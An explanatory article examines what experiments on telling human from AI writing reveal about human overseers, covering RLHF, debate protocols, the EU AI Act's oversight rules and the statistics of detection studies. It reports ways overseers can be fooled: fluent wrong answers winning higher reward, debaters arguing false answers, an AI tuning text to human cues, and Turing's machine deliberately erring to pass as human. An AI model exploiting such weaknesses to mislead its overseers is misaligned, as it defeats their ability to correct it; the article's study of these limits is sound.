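# What experiments on telling humans from AI reveal about the reliability of human overseers

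## What human overseers do and what discrimination experiments test

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. An overseer is a person whose evaluation of an AI system's output is used to train the system, approve what it produces or correct it.

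A separate and older line of research asks people to tell humans and machines apart. In a discrimination experiment, participants read a text, weigh an argument or chat with a partner, then judge whether the source is a human or an AI system. People who cannot tell that a machine wrote an essay may also be unable to tell when a machine has made a mistake, but these are different failures, and the first does not necessarily imply the second. Anyone deciding how far to rely on human evaluators needs to know how strongly the two are related.

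### Where AI systems depend on human evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. Then they sample outputs from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

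The overseer's part in this is a small choice, repeated many times. In the arrangement that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an annotator sees a query and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Researchers commonly describe these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the annotator prefers answer 1 is

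P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training finds the rewards that best fit the annotators' choices, and the formula has no term for truth. If annotators tend to pick a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the fluent wrong answer gets the higher reward and the language model produces more like it. This is why *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats reliance on a human's ability to judge outputs as a basic limitation of RLHF.

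Human ratings are no longer the only feedback used to train language models. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that makes a language model useful after its initial training on text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Ratings still matter most where no such check exists, which is also where it is hardest to find out whether the raters were right.

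Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions, which stress different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on training models well with limited human attention. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". An overseer of a modern AI agent can face both difficulties, since the agent may work faster than anyone can read and in a field the overseer does not know.

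The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. Lying is a poor strategy so long as the opponent can expose the lie in a way the judge finds convincing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the human judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. This is attractive because the judge need not be able to do the task. It is also a weakness, because debate succeeds only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias*. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opponent. Such protocols are still largely confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate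 Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

Outside the laboratories, overseers usually review an AI system's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts reviewers by how directly they take part in decisions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist reads the scan with the tool's help, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. One person can both use the tool and oversee it, as the radiologist does when overriding a wrong finding.

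A reviewer's approval can also be a formality. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions. As a warning, it cites a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

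### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop such systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

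Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The clause requires only awareness, and Article 14 sets no rate at which an overseer must catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also find it odd that the duty falls on the provider, since the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload and working conditions help cause it. They see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than issue a notice. However, overseers who are too suspicious of the system will reject correct outputs.

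Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The package came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, a law firm, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated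 products in Annex I.

It is still unclear how to test whether a given human oversight arrangement satisfies Article 14. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and resource-intensive experiments with people who oversee AI systems in varied settings. Discrimination experiments take fewer resources, which is one reason to ask whether we can learn anything about overseers from them.

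### From the imitation game to present experiments

The design goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. He started from a game in which an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. They communicate in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that voices don't identify the players. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The machine therefore had to do only as well as the man, not deceive the interrogator every time. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players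 correctly after five minutes of questions.

Turing called the players "witnesses", and the human or machine being questioned in a Turing test is still called a witness. In current versions, a judge chats with a single witness, or with a human and a machine side by side. In other discrimination experiments, the judge reads essays or arguments instead of having a conversation, marks each as human or AI, and sometimes rates their own confidence. Researchers may give the machine a persona prompt, which instructs it to play a particular human character. In every format, the researchers know the true source of each item because they arranged it, so they can score the answers without expertise in the essays' subjects.

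### Judging origin and judging quality

One of Turing's specimen exchanges shows the difference between telling humans from machines and checking their work. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it as a machine. The wrong digit therefore suggests to an interrogator that the witness is human, while someone who has to approve the sum has reason to send it back whoever did the adding.

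An overseer usually already knows whether a person or a machine produced the work. Suppose one model produces a hundred answers and ten of them are wrong. A perfect detector of machine text would label all hundred as machine-written, which would not help the overseer find the ten errors. A careful checker could find every error without knowing whether a person or a machine had made it. Being good at one task therefore does not guarantee being good at the other.

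Overseeing an AI and telling its writing from a human's may still draw on the same abilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the search for errors with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of item (sensitivity) from how readily they give one answer rather than the other (response bias, or criterion). Researchers can score discrimination experiments in the same terms. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as looking for cues, noticing some of them and interpreting what they notice, until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A judge deciding whether a machine wrote an essay does much the same. The essay doesn't show who wrote it, and an AI's output often doesn't include the fact that would expose an error, so both readers rely on surface signs. For example, a judge may take a spelling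 mistake as a sign of a human writer, and an overseer may mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

The two settings are also alike in that the machine's output has been pushed towards passing inspection. A machine in Turing's game tries to give the answers a human would naturally give, and RLHF moves a model towards the answers raters prefer. The signs that readers normally trust may therefore no longer be reliable.

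Overseers may have system logs, confidence estimates, outside benchmarks and time to look things up, while a judge in an experiment typically has only the text or the conversation, so overseers ought to do better in that respect. But the judge's instructions warn that a machine may be present, whereas an overseer often has good reason to trust the system. Recchia and colleagues study evaluators who know that a model is right most of the time, though not always. Such evaluators are at risk of automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues take to include paying too little attention to contrary information, and confirmation bias, the broader habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief. The researchers suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a system is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Discrimination experiments that hide the source leave little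 room for automation bias, so they could make human judgement look better than it is under oversight.

Overseers also sometimes have to judge questions that have no agreed right answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can score how well people detect unfair outputs. Scoring guesses about whether a human or an AI wrote an essay doesn't require such a choice.

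Turing described a version of his game that comes closer to oversight. He wrote that without the human competitor, the game resembles a viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner knows who the candidate is but not whether the candidate understands the answers, and finds out by asking more questions.

How far results about judges apply to overseers is debatable, and the answer may differ for accuracy, confidence and susceptibility to persuasion.

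Accuracy can easily mislead as a measure of oversight, although it seems the simplest one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever answer the model chooses. If the model is mostly truthful, this judge is nearly always right but exercises no oversight. Approving all hundred answers in the example above gives 90 per cent accuracy but catches none of the ten errors.

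Confidence matters because overseers can send cases they are unsure about to an expert. This can catch their mistakes only if they feel unsure when they are wrong. If they are wrong but certain, they will approve the case themselves. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Susceptibility to persuasion is how much an argument sways someone, regardless of whether it is sound. A person can read essays accurately and still give in when a fluent opponent pushes back. In debate, the judge hears two fluent debaters, at least one of whom is arguing for a wrong answer.

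## How to set up and score a discrimination experiment

Careful experiments on whether people can tell a machine from a human have produced nearly opposite results. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that judges did no better than chance against three language models. The studies used different models and prompts, so their designs can't explain the whole difference. Still, readers need to know how an experiment was set up and scored to interpret its accuracy figure.

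### Texts, pairs and conversations

The simplest design shows a judge one text and asks whether a human or an AI wrote it. This is close to ordinary life, where an email arrives without a human-written version to compare it with. The drawback is that judges differ in how machine-like a text must seem before they call it AI. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) leaned towards calling content human-made, especially social media posts.

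In a paired design, judges see one human text and one AI text and say which is which. A general preference for answering "human" can't affect the score, because the judge has to use each label once. A preference for whichever text comes first can still affect it, so experimenters should show each pair in both orders. They should also vary the question. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked some judges to find the human's answer and others to find the AI's. These tasks are logically the same when one of each is on the screen, but judges looking for the AI did better.

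Pairing human and AI outputs probably overstates how well people would do in most oversight work, since an overseer rarely has a human version of the same output for comparison. RLHF annotators do compare two answers, but a machine usually wrote both.

Researchers must also choose whether judges read texts or question witnesses live. If judges only read, hundreds of them can see the same texts, and researchers can check whether a few odd texts account for the result. In a live conversation, the judge can follow up a suspicion. But each conversation happens only once, and the human witness may be dull or half-hearted, which helps the machine. The machine's speed can also give it away, so Jones and Bergen delayed its replies according to the length of the messages.

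Jones and Bergen prefer three-party tests, in which a judge questions two witnesses, a human and a machine, to two-party tests with a single witness. The judge can then compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one witness is a machine. Two-party results are also easy to misread. In an earlier two-party study that they cite, judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often the same judges called real humans human. If they also did so 54 per cent of the time, they couldn't tell the difference, but if they did so 80 per cent of the time, they could tell to a fair degree, even though GPT-4 fooled them more often than not.

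### Warnings, matching and a machine that should fail

Most judges know that they may be dealing with a machine. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, instead placed AI agents in small group chats as ordinary teammates and asked the 786 human participants only afterwards which teammates had been human and which had been AI. This design measures whether people notice a machine unprompted. It is a poor measure of whether they could find one if they tried, because nobody had a reason to ask probing questions during the chat.

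Matching the AI text to the human text removes giveaways that the experimenter doesn't want to study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had the model write each article from the title, subtitle and length of a human one. In a Finnish Turing test, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told the model to use about as many words as the human witness. Zhao and colleagues did not match length, and judges relied heavily on the fact that GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. Whether this spoils the result depends on the research question, because some models really are long-winded and an editor screening submissions is free to use that as a clue.

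Zhao and colleagues matched their texts on correctness. The texts were answers to questions about short stories, and they kept only the correct ones so that no judge could identify the machine by a mistake in its reasoning. This is sensible for a study of style, but it removes the mistakes that an overseer has to look for.

A score near 50 per cent may also mean that the judges weren't trying. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Judges picked the human over ELIZA in about 77 per cent of the five-minute games and 83 per cent of the fifteen-minute games, so they weren't simply clicking at random. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI, so not every error was careless. The check shows that judges can detect a crude difference, but showing that they can detect a subtle one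 might take far more games.

Segersven and Henttonen didn't include a weak machine in their test, which makes their near-even result harder to interpret. But their judges did reliably worse when they based their verdicts on the witnesses' language, and random clicking wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

When the judge sees one item at a time, scoring starts with the hit rate (the share of AI items flagged as AI) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human items flagged as AI).

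Signal detection theory explains how to combine them. Suppose that every text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is, somewhere on a single scale. Human texts vary and so do AI texts, so the impressions form two bell curves, which the basic theory assumes are equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, marks the point on the scale above which the judge answers "AI". Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the usual formulas:

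d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds of text apart. The judge leans towards answering "human" if c is positive and "AI" if c is negative.

In a study by Russell and colleagues, four people who didn't use language models for writing flagged an average of 56.7 per cent of AI texts and 51.7 per cent of human texts. The z values of these rates are 0.17 and 0.04, so d′ is about 0.13 and the two curves nearly coincide. Five people who often used language models for writing flagged an average of 92.7 per cent of AI texts and 4.0 per cent of human texts. Those z values are 1.45 and −1.75, so d′ is about 3.2 and the curves barely overlap.

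The percentage of correct answers is not enough to measure a judge's skill, because it also depends on whether the judge favors one answer. The three imaginary judges below are equally good at telling AI texts from human ones and differ only in how strongly they favor answering "AI" or "human".

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the texts are AI | Accuracy if a tenth are AI |
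|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Leans towards "human" | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62% | 87% |
| Leans towards "AI" | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 62% | 37% |

Anyone who ranked these judges by accuracy would be ranking their habits, and the ranking would change with the mix of texts.

The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters when researchers test whether training works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Analysts might have become more willing to answer "AI" without getting better at telling the images apart, and that alone can raise accuracy if they were too trusting before. The researchers therefore calculated both d′ (sensitivity) and c (bias) before and after the training.

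The choice of measure can also make the lean look smaller than it is. Yan and colleagues report a hit rate of 31.7 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 27.6 per cent. They describe the lean towards "human" as slight, based on a β of 1.065, where 1 means no lean. But β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, where c is the criterion, so it stays close to 1 whenever d′ is close to 0, however strongly the judges lean. For the same rates, c is 0.54, a considerable lean. Some of that comes from counting "not sure" answers as failures to flag an AI. Without those answers, c falls to about 0.37, while d′ hardly moves from 0.12.

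If a judge flags all 30 AI articles, z(100%) is infinite and so is d′. A common correction adds half a flag to the count and one item to the total, which turns 30 out of 30 into 30.5 out of 31, or 98.4 per cent. Near 100 per cent, small differences in the flag rate change d′ a lot, so the gap between a d′ of 3.2 and one of 3.3 is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Scoring pairs

In a paired design the judge compares two impressions and picks the text that seems more machine-like. The gap between the two impressions is d′ on average. Both impressions vary, so the gap varies more than either of them does alone, by a factor of √2. For a judge who doesn't favour one position, this gives

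proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. To get d′ from a paired result, multiply z(proportion correct) by √2.

Another common score is the area under the curve that plots a judge's hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. This area equals the proportion correct in pairs, as *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this area and the same √2 conversion to score language models that act as judges.

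Judging is easier when people can compare a human text with an AI text. A judge with a d′ of 1 gets at best 69 per cent right on single texts, if half are AI, and 76 per cent right on pairs. A score of 70 per cent is therefore a weaker performance on pairs, where it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, than on single texts, where it corresponds to about 1.05. Servajean and Servajean point out that using pairs also makes the assumption of equally wide curves easier to defend.

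Not all researchers divide by √2. Zhao and colleagues counted a hit when the judge answered "first" and the target really was first, then subtracted z values as if for single items, which makes d′ for pairs √2 times larger. When the machine was GPT-5, their judges had a d′ of 0.77 when looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 when looking for the human's, or about 0.54 and 0.19 on the single-item scale. They also calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four judgements in each order, and corrected for perfect scores. With so few judgements, the correction keeps even a pair that every judge got right from scoring above about 2.6. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.2 above.

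### When a result near chance means little

If judges don't do significantly better than chance, the experiment may have been too small to show a difference that exists. The result therefore doesn't establish that people can't tell humans from AI, though researchers often conclude that it does.

In the Finnish test, 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had announced beforehand that the model would pass if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. But the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly one third of decided verdicts being right to two thirds. If judges could pick the human 60 per cent of the time, an experiment with 36 verdicts would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five takes about 194 independent verdicts, or about 780 if the true accuracy is 55 per cent. This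 pass mark also makes it easier for the machine to pass when the experiment is smaller.

Larger studies have the same problem in their subgroups. Undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's experiment chose the human over LLaMa-3.1 with a persona prompt in 59 of 108 games, or 55 per cent, with an interval of about 45 to 64 per cent. Jones and Bergen recognised the problem, and in a preprint of the same work, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), they explain that they halved their p-values in this test, which makes it harder to declare a pass. Their result for GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt doesn't depend on failing to find an effect, because judges picked it as the human significantly more than half the time. Strictly speaking, such judges can tell the two apart but mislabel them.

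To show that judges are at chance, researchers have to say in advance what range of differences they would ignore, and then show that the whole interval falls inside it. Servajean and Servajean, who test language models and not people, ignore differences in d′ of up to 0.1. If an interval lies partly outside that range, they call the result inconclusive. Yan and colleagues describe a d′ of 0.117, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.257, as chance level, but by this standard it is inconclusive. The standard is strict. A d′ of 0.1 corresponds to 52.8 per cent correct when items are shown in pairs, and even judges who scored exactly 50 per cent would have to make about 1,200 independent judgements to meet it.

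Claims about individual judges require even more data. Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant, found that the scores clustered around zero, and concluded that the average did not mask a skilled minority. But each participant judged only two teammates, and only those in mixed groups met one human and one AI. Even for them, one answer about each is not enough to tell whether a judge was skilled or lucky.

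### Many judgements about few writers

These calculations assume that judgements are independent. Eight answers from one person are not independent, because a suspicious judge tends to be suspicious every time, and neither are a hundred answers about one text. A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent judgements by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 judgements per text and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is about 6, so 2,000 judgements carry about as much information as 340 independent ones.

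Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking one judgement from each of their 3,824 human participants. They also calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs of answers, which accounts for some pairs being easier than others.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with an AI chatbot to help them. Tabach warned 12 of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the piece they thought a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers had the chatbot. The experiment therefore measures whether a warning makes people hand in something that seems more human. Despite the title, it doesn't measure how well people detect AI.

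Judges picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13 per cent of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach applied a binomial test, which treats each comparison as a separate coin toss, and got a p-value of 0.000243. But there were only 41 documents, so each appeared in about a hundred comparisons, and some seemed far more human than others. Judges chose the most convincing one 76.5 per cent of the time and the least convincing one 29.8 per cent of the time. If a few people with a natural style happened to be in the warned group, judges would pick that group's writing more often even if the warning had no effect.

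One writer accounts for about half of the effect. This person was in the warned group, never sent the chatbot a message, and wrote two of the pieces that judges most often took for human (correctly). Without those two pieces, the warned writers' share drops from 54.13 to 52.11 per cent. Tabach concludes that the effect is weaker but still there. However, the same binomial test on the remaining 1,821 comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant even on the generous assumption that all the comparisons are independent.

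Tabach warns in the limitations section that clustering may make the p-value too small, and leaves to future work a mixed-effects model that would allow for differences between judges and between documents. Tabach argues that the effect is still believable because it appears for both sides of the remote-work question and at different levels of confidence and reading speed. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same 21 people wrote the texts in every subset. Someone who writes naturally in favour of remote work probably writes naturally against it too.

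A fairer quick test counts documents instead of comparisons. Judges chose 15 of the 23 warned documents more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.03. There may well be a real difference, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value of 0.000243 implies. This test also still treats two pieces by the same person as independent.

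With ten thousand more judges, we would know very precisely how human these 41 documents seem, but we would be almost as unsure about warned writers in general. Trials of overseers can have the same problem, since a thousand reviews of the same ten planted errors are mostly evidence about those ten errors.

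## How well people identify machine-written text

Clark and colleagues (2021) found that untrained readers couldn't tell passages written by humans from those written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent, according to Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Text from earlier models was generally easier to identify, according to the 2024 paper *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, but Köbis and Mossink (2021) found that people mostly failed to distinguish human poems from those of GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-3.

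### Shared cues that mislead

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) trained language models to write job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, which readers have practical reasons to judge well. In six experiments, they asked 4,600 people whether a person or a machine had written each text. The participants were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

The judges tended to agree about which profiles seemed human, because they relied on the same cues rather than guessing. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a model that has learned from people's profiles writes about "my family" too. *How can we tell whether we are talking to a computer* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2024), a retelling for schools, describes these cues as rules of thumb that people use unconsciously. The researchers could predict which profiles people would take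 for human, and they showed that an AI system could use such predictions to make its text more convincing.

These judges agreed fairly well on how machine-like each dating profile seemed, but their impressions had almost nothing to do with who wrote it. Adding more judges doesn't help with this kind of error, because they are likely to misjudge the same profiles.

An informal test by the novelist Mark Lawrence shows the same pattern. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 people voted on eight very short stories. Most voters were right about three and wrong about three, and the vote was evenly split on the other two. If the voters had guessed at random, all eight votes would have been close to even.

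With poetry, shared cues can push accuracy below chance. In one experiment that Dibia cites, readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Smithsonian magazine quotes a participant who complained that a poem by T. S. Eliot made no sense and could not be the work of someone with feelings.

### Thirty recent studies

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-made text, images or voices. In 17 studies, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In six they concluded that people could, and in seven they took no clear position. Ramos also calculated 95 per cent intervals for 34 accuracy figures from these studies. Only two of the 24 figures for text had intervals entirely above 50 per cent.

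Two out of 24 sounds damning, but the count depends heavily on how Ramos calculated the intervals. Most of the studies published a single accuracy figure for all their judgements together, so Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each rater had judged. With n raters, an interval of the type Ramos used (a Wilson interval) lies above 50 per cent only if

proportion correct > 0.5 + 0.98/√n

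With two raters, this threshold is 119 per cent, which nobody can reach. The table applies the formula to some of the text studies in the review.

| What the raters judged | Raters | Share correct | Share needed to count as above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statements for a physical therapy course | 2 | 97% and 99% | Unattainable |
| Radiology reports on spine scans | 5 | 78% | 94% |
| Half-marathon training plans | 6 | 67% | 90% |
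| Surgical research manuscripts | 20 | 54% | 72% |
| Extracts resembling German theses | 63 | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts | 62% |
| Restaurant reviews | 151 | 53% | 58% |
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 | 66% | 54% |

The first row comes from a study by Goodman and colleagues (2025), in which two raters scored 99 per cent. That score requires at least 67 judgements, and anyone guessing would be extremely unlikely to reach it. Yet Ramos's method does not distinguish these two raters from people who guess. Russell and colleagues tested five frequent users of language models who hardly ever made a mistake, but they would have cleared their threshold of 94 per cent by less than a percentage point. Twelve of the 21 text studies in the review had 21 raters or fewer, so their raters needed to score at least 71 per cent to count as better than chance by this method.

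The intervals are too wide because the formula treats each rater's score as a single right-or-wrong answer. The score of someone who judges fifty texts is an average, and averages vary much less from person to person than single answers do. The formula would allow correctly for differences between raters only if each rater got every text right or every text wrong. Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on whether the sample size counts judges or judgements. The 54.13 per cent that Tabach found in comparisons of AI-assisted essays is significantly above chance if the sample size is 1,999 comparisons, but not if it is 251 judges.

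Ramos has reason to be cautious about small groups. Two excellent raters prove that someone can do the task, but they give little evidence of how many other people could. A confidence interval calculated across raters can also be too narrow if hundreds of people judged the same few texts.

The count of 17 also needs qualifying. Four of those studies used images or voices. In another, Fiedler and Döpke's (2025) study of German theses, lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is poor but above zero, and Fiedler and Döpke themselves described the result as slightly better than chance. A study by Kober and colleagues (2026) is one of the 17, but it also supplied one of the two text figures that Ramos found to be above chance.

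The studies with many raters are a better test, because the formula is least misleading for them. Five of the text studies had more than a hundred raters. Four of these, on restaurant reviews, social media accounts, medical exam questions and texts of various kinds, found accuracy at or near chance. The fifth, the Hungarian study, found 66 per cent. So Ramos's broad conclusion holds up for ordinary readers, even though "2 of 24" is a bad way to support it. For application statements, essays and manuscripts, Ramos gives an average accuracy of 58 per cent, weighted by the number of raters. If half the texts are AI and the judges aren't biased towards either answer, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

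Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, so the review may have missed work in computer science, where results often appear first as preprints. The studies it covers also used older models than their publication dates suggest. For example, the 2026 studies of exam questions and surgical manuscripts used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and ChatGPT-4, released in 2023.

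In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people. Participants rated each article on two sliding scales, one for whether a human or a machine had written it and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. They couldn't reliably identify machine-written articles, and Loth and colleagues report the same for each of the six models they tested. The result doesn't rule out a small ability to do so.

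*A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, asked people to identify the source of short justifications for moral and non-moral choices. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75 per cent. That is better than in most of the studies Ramos reviewed, but still far too low for a safeguard.

### Differences that readers overlook

AI text still differs from human text by at least some simple measures, even when people score near 50 per cent at telling them apart. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one essay question to 240 people and to four versions of ChatGPT, which wrote 30 essays each. They measured each essay's vocabulary in six ways, including its length, the number of different words, and how varied the words were within every stretch of 50.

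The AI essays differed significantly from the human ones on all six measures. People with doctorates and people who had finished only high school wrote with similar lexical diversity, as did native and non-native speakers. The models differed from every one of these groups on nearly every measure, and the two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed the most. Text from newer models may therefore be easier for a program to identify, even if it is harder for readers.

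Kendro and colleagues cite Wen and Laporte (2025), who found that raters couldn't identify AI narratives, even though GPT-3.5 used a measurably less varied vocabulary than people did and GPT-4 a more varied one. Readers don't count repeated words, and they may not know whether to expect more or fewer from a machine. Kendro and colleagues didn't ask anyone to guess who wrote the essays in their own study.

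The models in the essay study also weren't told to sound human or to match the length of a human essay, so a careful prompt might remove some of the differences. Still, readers failed at least partly because they missed differences that were there. This is more hopeful for oversight than if the texts were truly indistinguishable, because an overseer can use a tool to detect differences that people miss. The tool and the person might also catch different cases. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, a 2024 study of AI-written survey answers, found only a weak, non-significant correlation between people's accuracy and that of automatic detectors (p = 0.113). This doesn't rule out that people and detectors found some of the same texts difficult.

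### Short stories and their labels

Sears and Weisberg, two psychologists at Villanova University, published three experiments on short fiction in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* under the title *Bot or not*. The study drew wide press coverage in August 2026. Two of the experiments tested whether readers could identify the human author, and the other tested how much readers' beliefs matter.

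In one experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that a human or an AI had written the story. These labels were true for some readers and false for others, for both kinds of story, so the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers rated the AI stories about 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Believing that a human had written the story raised ratings by about 3 per cent.

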